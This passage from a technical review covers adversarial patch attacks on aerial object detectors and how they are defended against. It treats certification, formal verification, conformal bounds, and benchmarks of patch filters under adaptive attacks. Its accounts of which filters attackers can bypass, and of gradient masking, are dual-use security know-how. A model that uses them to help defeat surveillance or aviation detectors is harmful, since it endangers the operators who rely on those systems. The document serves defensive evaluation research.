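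The computation required is less of an obstacle for aerial work that doesn't need immediate results. Xiang and colleagues suggest running *ObjectSeeker* on recorded video, or on only some of the frames in a live system. An operator could store the footage, analyse it on the ground and compare the result with what the drone reported in flight.

### Certificates for images from a live camera

Certified recall is measured on patch-free test images labelled with the correct boxes. During a flight, the operator doesn't have the correct boxes and can't be sure that the image is patch-free. The certification program for *ObjectSeeker* therefore cannot run on a live image, although the defence can.

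Recent studies of classifiers address this problem. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking certificates can't cover an image that already carries a successful patch. Those certificates require the complete image and all its masked versions to receive the same label. A successful patch changes the label of the complete image, but the mask that removes the patch restores the correct label.

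*MRCert* applies further masks to check whether the image contains no patch, one patch or more, and uses a different test in each case. On ImageNet, with patches of 16 pixels, it recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of attacked images, where *PATCHCURE* certified none. *MRCert* assumes that every image is either clean or a clean image with a patch added. An earlier method from the same group (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*) guarantees a warning about harmful patches instead of a corrected label, including for some images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

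Both methods certify one label for a whole image. A detector would need a similar test for every car, including cars it has missed. Without such a test, an operator may know that 15% of the objects in a test set were certified, but not which cars in the current frame a patch could hide.

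## Formal verification of detectors for aircraft

Formal verification analyzes a network's calculations to determine what it can output for a whole set of images, whereas smoothing and masking certificates come from running a detector many times on altered copies of an image. Verification leaves the detector unchanged and takes no random samples.

*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach from classifiers to detectors. For example, the set might contain all images that differ from one runway photograph by at most δ in each colour value, and the condition might be that the detected box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real runway. A verifier may prove that the condition holds for the whole set, find an image that violates it (a counterexample), or stop without an answer because it has run out of time or its estimates are too rough.

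### From pixel ranges to box edges

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value by a range and calculates the range of every later value in the network. Suppose a tiny network has two input pixels, a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. Its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

The lowest value of h₁ is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the highest is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The lowest value of h₂ uses the smallest a and the largest b, which gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the highest is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The "max(0, ...)" operation, known as a ReLU, changes neither range because both are positive. It would turn a range from −0.2 to 0.3 into one from 0 to 0.3.

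If h₁ is between 0.7 and 1.1, h₂ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the last layer computes the left edge of a box as 100 + 10 · (h₁ − h₂), then the edge lies between 100 + 10 · (0.7 − 0.5) = 102 and 100 + 10 · (1.1 − 0.1) = 110. The same calculation gives ranges for the other three edges.

These ranges are safe but too wide. Since h₁ − h₂ equals 2b, the edge lies between 104 and 108. IBP doubles the width because it combines a low value of a in h₁ with a high value of a in h₂, although a is the same pixel in both. The error tends to grow with every layer.

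CROWN, another bounding method, describes each value by linear formulas in the original pixels. In the example, *a* cancels out and the result is exact. In larger networks CROWN also approximates, but its ranges are usually much narrower. CROWN-IBP combines the two methods and needs less computation than CROWN.

### The IoU verifier of Airbus and ONERA

To check whether every possible box is good enough, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, added a second step that converts the edge ranges into the lowest possible IoU. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, compared a simple way of doing this with a tighter one.

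Suppose a detector places a 20 by 10 pixel box exactly on an object, and the first step shows that each edge can move by up to 1 pixel in either direction. The simple method bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. The intersection is smallest when the box shrinks to 18 by 8 pixels, an area of 144. The detected box is largest at 22 by 12 pixels, an area of 264, so the union is at most 200 + 264 − 144 = 320. The lower bound on the IoU is therefore 144/320 = 0.45, which fails a threshold of 0.5.

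No real box can have this IoU, because it would have to measure 18 by 8 and 22 by 12 pixels at once. The tighter method uses the fact that IoU falls when an edge moves away from its correct position, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Chiang and colleagues check the same 16 combinations in median smoothing. In this example, the worst is the 18-by-8 box, which lies entirely inside the object, so its IoU is 144/200 = 0.72. The detector therefore passes under the tighter method with the same edge ranges.

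Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The network outputs a single box, so there are no duplicates for NMS to remove, and it gives only the box's four edges, without a class label or an objectness score. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport in Reykjavík, viewed in clear weather from 0.6 to 2 kilometres from the runway. They scaled the images to 256 by 256 pixels, and the runway boxes cover 70 to 706 pixels.

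The team allowed three kinds of change. White noise alters each colour value independently, up to a limit. A brightness change adds the same amount to all values, and a contrast change scales them all by the same factor. The table shows the share of runway images that each method verified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, using CROWN for the edge ranges.

| Change | Size | Simple IoU bound | Tight IoU bound |
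|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The tight bound verified more images in every row, with the largest gain for white noise. The results depend just as much on how the edge ranges are computed. With ranges from CROWN-IBP, the tight bound verified only 8.3% of images at a noise level of 0.0004, and with ranges from plain IBP, it verified none in any test.

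The samples are small, and their exact size is unclear. The shares for noise and brightness are consistent with 36 images, perhaps because the team left out four of 40 images on which the detector failed even before any change was made. The shares for contrast are consistent with neither 36 nor 40.

The tight bound takes longer to compute than the simple one, but Cohen and colleagues found this time negligible compared with the time needed to compute the edge ranges. They ran the tests on a 20-core processor with 64 gigabytes of memory.

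The verified changes are tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, white noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, almost 80 times smaller than the 8-step limit common in adversarial training. An 8-bit image cannot store such a small change, although scaling down a larger image can produce one. The largest brightness change in the table is about two steps.

The guarantee also weakened with distance. When Cohen and colleagues tested images from one landing approach with brightness changes of up to 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 in one image, and they concluded that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. This fits with IoU being sensitive when boxes are small, but a bound of 0.34 doesn't prove that the detector fails, since CROWN's ranges may be wider than the real ones. They leave open at what distance a runway detector should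 be stable, and with what IoU threshold.

A landing system must then find the runway's corners inside the detected box. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier verification of a network for this second task. Their own detector passed on every image with white noise of up to 0.0002, while the corner network passed only up to 0.00000001. They combined the two by taking the smaller limit, so the system's verified tolerance is 20,000 times smaller than the detector's. They call this combination naive. Among other things, it ignores that noise can move the detected box and so change the part of the image the corner network receives.

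### Existing tools on larger detectors

Raviv and colleagues tried to verify detectors with α-β-CROWN, a tool designed mainly for classifiers. They first applied it to an unmodified, medium-sized YOLOv5 and had to shrink the COCO images to 64 by 48 pixels to save memory. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, or about two and a half colour steps, the tool found images in which the IoU of the detector's box fell below 0.5. Other counterexamples made the detector mislabel objects, miss them or report extra ones. Every setting ended in a counterexample or a time-out, so the tool never produced a proof.

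They then added the IoU check to the network as extra layers. To avoid the division in the IoU formula, these layers test whether

intersection − τ · union > 0

where τ is the IoU threshold. For the 18-by-8 box in the earlier example and a threshold of 0.5, the result is 144 − 0.5 × 200 = 44, so the box passes.

Raviv and colleagues tested this version on two small networks from Cohen and colleagues, one for runways and one for handwritten digits. The tool proved both networks robust to noise of 0.0001 and found counterexamples at 0.01, with consistent results across the images. These levels differ by a factor of 100, so they only roughly locate where the networks begin to fail. Raviv and colleagues conclude that their methods proved or refuted the robustness of YOLOv5, but the proofs they describe cover only the small networks.

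An image with several objects needs a further check that each detection matches exactly one real object. Raviv and colleagues represent each possible match by a value of 0 or 1, but approximate the jump between the two with a smooth curve. They warn that this approximation makes the verification incomplete. Verifying a detector on an aerial image of a car park would depend heavily on the matching check.

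Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has supplied a more realistic test. *Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) provides a YOLO detector with millions of parameters, drone images from the SeaDronesSee dataset, and properties to verify. The properties allow changes only near the people or boats the detector has to find, which is closer to a patch attack than noise over the whole image is. Kirov and colleagues suggest that later versions could include more meaningful changes, such as turning a life jacket from red to blue.

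The benchmark became part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists it among the unscored problems. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a Collins Aerospace benchmark, apparently for the same task, on which tools found counterexamples in about 13 to 15 seconds each.

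*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the tools PyRAT and α-β-CROWN each found six counterexamples on this benchmark and proved no properties. Both scored 100% because the competition counts a counterexample as a solved problem, but for an operator the result means that the detector failed all six checks. Proofs are possible for some YOLO-type networks, however. On a traffic-sign benchmark, each tool proved 11 properties and found counterexamples to 28.

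### Why full-size detectors remain out of reach

Memory is the first obstacle. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes for a YOLO network with 640-by-640-pixel images. They say existing detector verifiers can handle only two or three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones.

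The number of layers seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Judging by its layer sizes, the runway network of Cohen and colleagues has about 17 million weights, almost all in one fully connected layer. YOLOv11n has only 3 million parameters, but YOLO networks have many more layers, and each one can widen the ranges.

Computing time is the second obstacle. If the input of a ReLU can be either positive or negative, the verifier may have to examine both cases. Thirty such ReLUs produce more than a billion combinations of cases. Modern tools avoid checking most of them, but time-outs remain common. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the computation needed by Reluplex, an early verifier, as exponential in the size of the network. Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Those networks take a handful of numbers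 as input instead of an image.

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, considers how formal methods could help assess the robustness of machine-learning models. According to EASA's announcement, the project covers the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The report identifies scalability as an open problem, especially for models with high-dimensional inputs.

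In slides about the ForMuLA project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as an anticipated way to meet some certification objectives. The project's worked example estimates how long equipment will remain usable, so it involves no bounding boxes. The findings feed into a later research project. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists that project's three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual maintenance inspection. ForMuLA therefore supports the use of formal methods in aviation, but provides no evidence that they work on an aerial detector.

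Verifying a detector against printed patches would be harder still. A verifier could represent a patch by letting every colour value inside it range from 0 to 1. Each range would then be 1,250 times as wide as for white noise of ±0.0004, and the verifier would have to repeat the check for every position the patch could take. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Raviv and colleagues attempt this.

Each proof also covers only one photograph and its close variations. Consecutive frames from a moving camera differ by far more than a tenth of a colour step, so each frame needs its own proof. Even a high share of verified images is therefore a test result for that sample and does not prove that the detector is robust on other images.

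### From pixel noise to camera motion

When an aircraft turns slightly, the whole scene shifts in its camera image. A noise limit large enough to include the new view would also include countless images that no camera could take, and the verifier would have to prove the property for all of them. In May 2026, Durand, Gariel and colleagues at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence published a method that describes the camera's movement directly (*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*).

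A homography is a formula that converts positions in one view of a flat surface into positions in another. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the point at the centre of the image moves by f · tan(ψ) pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a turn of 1° moves the point by about 17 pixels, more than the length of a car in xView.

The method has four steps:

1. For each pixel in the new view, the homography gives the matching point in the original image. The program interpolates between the pixels around that point, which gives the new pixel's value as a function of the camera's movement.
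2. It samples this function and fits straight lines below and above it.
3. The function may cross these lines between the samples. The program therefore calculates the largest possible crossing and moves the lines outwards by that amount.
4. A verifier called VENUS receives the lines for all pixels and checks whether the network's output can change.

The third step uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose a function is 0.50 at 0° and 0.54 at 1°, and cannot change by more than 0.2 per degree. Between the two angles, it can't exceed (0.50 + 0.54)/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.62. If this upper bound is too loose, the program divides the interval and takes more samples. All the lines depend on the same camera movement, so the verifier does not treat the pixels as independent.

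Durand and colleagues tested classifiers from VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition. For handwritten digits, they verified 76% of images as robust to sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for 10°. For traffic signs, they verified no images as robust to turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 metre in any direction. Verification took an average of 5,324 seconds on a laptop, and 178 checks timed out, so some of the unverified images may be robust.

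The team also tested a network trained on LARD that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They proved that its answer stays the same for 16% of the images under camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% under rotations of up to 1°. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 10 centimetres in less than 2 milliseconds. The network had no robustness training. Its answer may also stay the same for other images where the bounds are too loose to prove it.

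How the image border is filled can also affect the result. Rotation brings in parts of the scene that the original photograph does not show, and the program must fill them. For rotations of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the team verified 34% of images when it filled these areas with black and 42% when it repeated or reflected the edge of the image.

For camera shifts, the method assumes a mostly flat scene in which objects do not hide one another. Open ground seen from high above fits this assumption better than a street between tall buildings. Rotations around the camera's centre do not require a flat scene.

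Cohen and colleagues assume that the correct box stays in the same place, which is reasonable for noise, brightness and contrast. But when the camera moves, the runway moves in the image, so an extension to detectors would also need the verifier to compare the detected box with a moving target.

### Statistical guarantees for full-size detectors

Statistical methods can handle full-size detectors because they need only the outputs. Liu and colleagues run YOLO on tens of thousands of randomly altered copies of one image to estimate the range of each output. They then use an optimisation program to check whether a correct box survives non-maximum suppression (NMS) for every output in these ranges. If the check fails, they look for parts of the ranges that the network is unlikely to produce, remove them and check again.

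They applied this to medium and large YOLO networks, including YOLO11, with changes of up to one or two colour steps per pixel. With 37,000 altered copies, the method can guarantee with 98% confidence that the chosen kind of random noise makes an object disappear at most 2% of the time. The guaranteed IoU is only a rough guide, since it differed on average by about 0.4 to 0.5 from the worst value that a PGD attack found.

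An attacker chooses changes deliberately, so the remaining 2% could contain every image an attack would produce. In the *ARMOR* car-park tests, for example, random patches did almost no harm, while adaptive ones more than halved the fine-tuned detector's confidence.

Conformal prediction gives another kind of statistical guarantee. It measures a detector's errors on labelled calibration images and enlarges later boxes to allow for errors of similar size. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to runways in LARD. The next stage of a landing system crops the image to the detected box, and the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three runway corners in view, so a slightly oversized box is better than one that cuts off a corner.

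The user first chooses a permitted failure rate α. Zouzou and colleagues set it to 0.3, so the enlarged box should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. They divide the 30% equally among the four edges, so each may fail in 7.5% of cases. With 999 calibration boxes, for example, the program would sort the left edge's errors from smallest to largest and use the error at position (1 − 0.3/4) × (999 + 1) = 925 as the margin. It would then move the left edge of every new box outwards by this margin and repeat the procedure for the other edges.

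In tests with small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. The margin averaged between 7 and 12 pixels per edge, depending on the detector and on whether it was a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size.

Zouzou and colleagues also introduced a stricter version of mAP, which counts a detection only if its IoU is high enough and the predicted box contains the entire runway. YOLOv5 scored 96.9 on ordinary mAP but only 0.8 on the strict version, because its boxes nearly always cut off some of the runway. With fixed margins, it scored 92.7 on ordinary mAP and 56.9 on the strict version.

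At 70% coverage, the box can still cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten. Choosing a smaller α reduces these errors but makes the boxes larger. The percentage is also an average over many images and does not show which boxes are wrong. Cohen and colleagues verify fewer and much smaller changes on a much simpler network, but each proof covers every permitted change to its image.

The conformal guarantee holds only if the images in flight resemble the calibration images. An unfamiliar airport or camera may violate this assumption, and an attacker can violate it deliberately. If a pattern on the ground shifts a box by 40 pixels, a 12-pixel margin measured on unattacked images will be too small. If an attack hides the runway completely, there is no box to enlarge. Adding attacked images to the calibration set would help only if later attacks caused errors of similar size. Zouzou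 and colleagues mention variants of conformal prediction designed to keep coverage under attack, some of which use networks whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, but did not test these variants on runways.

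## Benchmark scores against adaptive attackers

Certificates cover only a small share of the vehicles that a roof patch could hide, so most operators will have to rely on empirical defences. Test results for these defences depend heavily on the attacks the testers chose. A filter can stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail against an attacker who has studied the filter.

### How a defence can hide a weakness

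PGD and most patch attacks follow the gradient of the detector's error. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the detector more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 118 becomes 128. Raising or lowering 118 by 1 still gives 128, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But lowering it by 7 gives 111, which the filter rounds to 96. An attacker with the common limit of 8 can therefore change the value the detector receives by 32, four times as much as without the filter. The filter would still score well on a benchmark that uses only ordinary gradient attacks.

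Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, report that defensive distillation, an early defence for classifiers, cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Such tiny gradients give an attack almost no guidance, even if a small change to the image would fool the classifier.

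Random defences can have a similar effect, because the gradient changes each time the defence runs. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many runs, replacing a blocked step with a smooth approximation, or computing the attack on another model.

Some attacks need no gradients, so a defence that only blocks gradients does not stop them. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), patches computed only from the detector's confidence scores suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images for YOLOv5 and 89.7% for Faster R-CNN. However, the detectors had no defence, and each image got its own patch, which an attacker on the ground could not arrange.

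### The record of broken defences

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images. Athalye and colleagues (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and bypassed all seven. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020, so publishing a warning about the problem had evidently not been enough to prevent it.

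*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It names gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness. Most of this work concerns classifiers and faint perturbations, but simple filters fail in newer applications too. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on web-shop pages, where an adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when JPEG compression was the defence.

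### What a sound evaluation checks

In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use adaptive attacks, try several kinds of attack, and confirm that each has converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks, as a popular response to this advice. AutoAttack is suited to testing classifiers against attacks with a limit on pixel changes. It does not design printed patches or account for a particular filter, so a patch defence needs its own test.

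Simple comparisons can reveal a broken test. An attack with more steps should do at least as much damage as one with fewer steps. An attack allowed to change the whole image should be able to hide every object, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. If an attack without gradients outperforms one with full access to them, the gradients are probably misleading. Evaluators should also vary the attack's starting point and loss function, since both affected the results of ARMOR's stress test.

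### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

Patch-removal filters are attractive because an operator can put one in front of an existing detector. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine empirical defences, most of them filters, and the certified defences *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then added these to photographs from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian images, to produce 94,000 attacked images of 416 by 416 pixels.

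Zheng and colleagues call the results a worst case because the attackers had full access to the detectors. But the attackers designed most of these patches without accounting for the defence, a filter in front of the detector. In the main comparison, they knew the detector but not the filter.

The table gives AP for people under hiding attacks, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The mean covers all detectors and attacks, and the lowest AP is the worst result for any one pairing of detector and attack. The last column summarises separate tests with adaptive attacks, which Zheng and colleagues describe mainly in words.

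| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Regions that a generative model finds unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | Vulnerable |
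| LGS | Areas with abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Easier to bypass |
| Adyolo | Patches, using a trained detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | Vulnerable |
| Segment and Complete (SAC) | Patches, using a trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy (disorder) | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
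| DIFFender | Differences that a diffusion model finds from clean images | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less vulnerable than NutNet |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have almost the same mean AP, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. An attacker who can try several patches will choose the most damaging one, so the lowest score is more useful to an operator than the mean. NutNet scored lowest with the transformer-based detector DDETR, which also had the lowest AP without a defence, at 4.6. Transformers therefore offer little protection when an attacker has access to the detector while computing the patch, even though DINO resisted transfer attacks well in the CEA List benchmark.

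A filter can also lower a detector's accuracy under attack. YOLOv7 was the most robust detector without a defence, with a mean AP of 65.1 under attack. NutNet lowered its AP to 63.7, and DIFFender lowered it to 56.5. NAPGuard helped YOLOv7 the most, but raised its AP only to 77.7. An operator should therefore test a filter with the detector that will be deployed, since a filter that performs well on average across eleven detectors may still make one of them less accurate.

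PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live use on a drone but fast enough for analysing selected recordings. SAC was the fastest defence, and NutNet was also among the faster ones.

All these scores come from photographs of people, usually taken from the ground. A pedestrian may fill much of a 416-pixel image, while a car in xView is about 15 pixels long. A patch covering a fifth of that car's box would measure about 7 by 7 pixels, which leaves very little detail for a filter to detect. The ranking in the table could easily change on aerial images.

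### Patch-finding accuracy as a misleading score

Developers sometimes judge a filter by how accurately it finds the patch, which Zheng and colleagues measured as the IoU between the filter's mask and the real patch. NAPGuard had by far the best masks. NutNet gave the best overall protection, although its masks were only average.

The mismatch also appears within single attacks. Against AdvPatch patches, SAC and PAD had almost the same mask scores, 20.9 and 21.4, but the detector's AP was 52.4 with SAC and 68.4 with PAD. The two methods make different masking errors. SAC tends to draw small masks that stay within the patch and may leave some of it visible, while PAD often masks too much background, which lowers its IoU but does little harm if the person remains visible.

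The method of averaging also affects the score. Suppose a filter masks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a large patch in one image and 20 of the 100 pixels in a small patch in another, with no false alarms. Pooling all the pixels gives a score of 8,020/10,100, or 0.79. Averaging the two images' scores gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2, or 0.50. Zheng and colleagues report both versions. Patches in aerial images are small, so the pooled score could hide an almost complete failure to mask them.

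Larger patches were easier to find, but the filters protected people less well against them. A large patch probably covers so much of the person that the detector still has trouble detecting them after the filter removes the pattern. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging defences by the detector's AP on the attacked objects.

### Patches that look natural

Some attack methods use generative models to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Most filters did little against these patches. With patches from GNAP, one of these methods, the undefended detectors averaged 73.5 AP. SAC left this figure unchanged, PAD raised it by 9.7 points and DIFFender lowered it by 6.0.

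Natural-looking patches get past the filter more easily, so PAD gains little against them, but they are still less dangerous than AdvPatch. Without a defense, they did much less damage than AdvPatch, under which AP was only 33.9. With PAD in place, AP was still higher under GNAP (83.2) than under AdvPatch (68.4).

Earlier work attributed this evasion to natural patches having fine detail similar to that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the patches' frequency content, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and found little difference between natural-looking patches and the others. They then measured how far apart sets of images lie in a neural network's features. The conventional patches had similar scores, while the natural-looking ones were further away. A filter trained mostly on conventional patches would therefore be poorly suited to detecting natural-looking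 ones.

If this is right, more varied training patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of their new dataset, and AP rose by an average of 15.1 points across seven attacks. The dataset did not include two of these attacks, which gives a better idea of how well the improvement carries over:

| Attack absent from the dataset | SAC, before and after | Adyolo, before and after | NAPGuard, before and after |
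|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak greatly raises the average, which would be 12.5 without it. Adyolo remained nearly useless against the same attack. Training on 94 patches clearly helps, but it does not show how well a filter will handle a new kind of patch, especially one designed to defeat that filter.

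### Which defences withstood adaptive attacks

The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues designed patches against the defences themselves. Among the defences trained or built to find patches directly, only PAD was largely unaffected, and SAC was easy to bypass. LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, was vulnerable to smooth patches. NutNet, the best defence in the main comparison, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which had the lowest mean AP.

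Zheng and colleagues give two kinds of explanation for the defences that held up. Zmask looks for strong responses inside the network and Jedi looks for high entropy, both of which patches need in order to work. An attacker can suppress these properties, but doing so weakens the patch. This advantage should survive a better attack, because evading the defence conflicts with fooling the detector. Unfortunately, detectors defended by either Zmask or Jedi had mean APs below 60 even before the attacker took the defence into account.

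DIFFender resists adaptive attacks because its diffusion model is partly random, which makes such attacks hard to optimise. A more patient attacker may be able to average out this randomness, so the resistance may not hold. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* notes that adaptive attacks have already lowered the robustness reported for diffusion-based cleaning of classifier inputs.

#### Does PAD resist attacks or obstruct them?

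Both kinds of explanation apply to PAD. It looks for regions whose meaning does not fit their surroundings, such as a square of abstract colours on a coat. A patch that does fit in may be too constrained to fool the detector, and if so, PAD's principle protects the detector. PAD also relies on SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model. Zheng and colleagues say this makes it difficult to optimise gradients for an adaptive attack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

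The results with natural-looking patches give some support to the principle. PAD raised AP by 9.7 points against GNAP and 13.4 against a second method, DM-NAP, more than any of the other five defences in that comparison. Nobody designed these patches to fool PAD, though, so the results show that it can detect more than garish patterns, but not how well it works against an attacker who targets it.

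An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by attacking PAD without gradients, or by computing patches on a simpler model trained to imitate its masks. If both attacks failed after a thorough search, the case for the principle would be much stronger. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes more than eight hours for a single photograph. A well-funded attacker could run the queries on many machines, so PAD's slowness may have protected it from testers more than it would from an adversary.

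PAD also has weaknesses that appear without an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres. On these photographs, several filters did better than PAD, although they had scored lower than it on digital images. PAD's masks often covered people as well as patches. PAD also gave the side-street cars in the ARMOR study little protection, even against a patch computed for the detector alone, so its resistance on pedestrian images did not carry over to them.

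### A measured score and a proof

Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defences separately because the defences' proofs assume that patches are limited in number and size. The table shows YOLOv3's AP under one attack, T-SEA, with one, two or three patches.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
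| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| *ObjectSeeker* | 69.2 | 68.9 | – |
| *DetectorGuard* | 68.5 | 68.3 | – |
| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 |

NutNet scores 18 points higher than *ObjectSeeker* with one patch. Both scores apply only to the patches tested, and a better attack could lower either. *ObjectSeeker* proves that no patch within its threat model can hide certain objects, while NutNet has no guarantee limiting how far its score could fall.

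The proof guarantees much less than the AP of 69.2 might suggest. In its developers' tests, *ObjectSeeker* certified fewer than a fifth of objects against a patch on the object itself, and any overlap with the object counted as a detection. An operator who expects attackers to reuse public patches would do better with NutNet. If an attacker studies the defence, the only assurance is that *ObjectSeeker* will still detect the certified share on images like those in the test, while NutNet might detect most of the people, none of them, or any number in between.

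AP is also a somewhat unfair measure of the two certified defences. *ObjectSeeker* adds boxes from partly masked images, and a box around half a person can fail the IoU threshold even though it shows that someone is there. *DetectorGuard* raises alerts, which AP has no natural way to count.

### Filters on drone images

SAC and similar filters find a patch and mask it out. This may work less well in aerial images, because small objects have little detail to spare. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, measured the effect of covering 20% of each vehicle's box with a patch, using VisDrone and seven detectors small enough for drones. The attack success rate was 53% for plain grey patches, 55% for random patches and 84% for adversarial patches.

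Pathak and colleagues average the success rate over different levels of recall, so these percentages are not simply the share of vehicles that disappeared. Average recall fell from 0.82 without patches to 0.65 with grey patches and 0.40 with adversarial ones. Even so, covering part of a vehicle harmed detection far more here than in the ARMOR car-park tests. The ARMOR detector had been fine-tuned on images from that one site, whereas VisDrone's images were taken from different heights and angles and in different light.

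Pathak and colleagues therefore treat a patch as an obstruction and try to restore the part of the vehicle underneath. Their filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. During training, a program covers parts of vehicles with ordinary textures, and the network learns to reproduce the original image. It never trains on adversarial patches or receives information about the detector, so an operator can replace the detector without retraining the filter.

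The filter lowered the success rate of adversarial patches from 84% to 59%. That is close to the 53% for a grey patch without a defence, so the filter seems to remove most of the effect of the adversarial pattern but restore only some of the hidden vehicle. The relative reduction was about 13% for grey patches and 21% for random ones. The team also trained a similar network to mask patches without repainting them, and found that masking alone was not enough. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that filling patches with black generally worked for pedestrians, who are usually much larger in the image.

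The repainting network has only 1.2 million parameters and adds about 4% to the processing time per image, so a drone could run it. But the tests left out vehicles that cover less than 0.1% of the image, which is about 20 by 20 pixels in the 640-by-640-pixel input. A typical car in xView is less than 20 pixels long.

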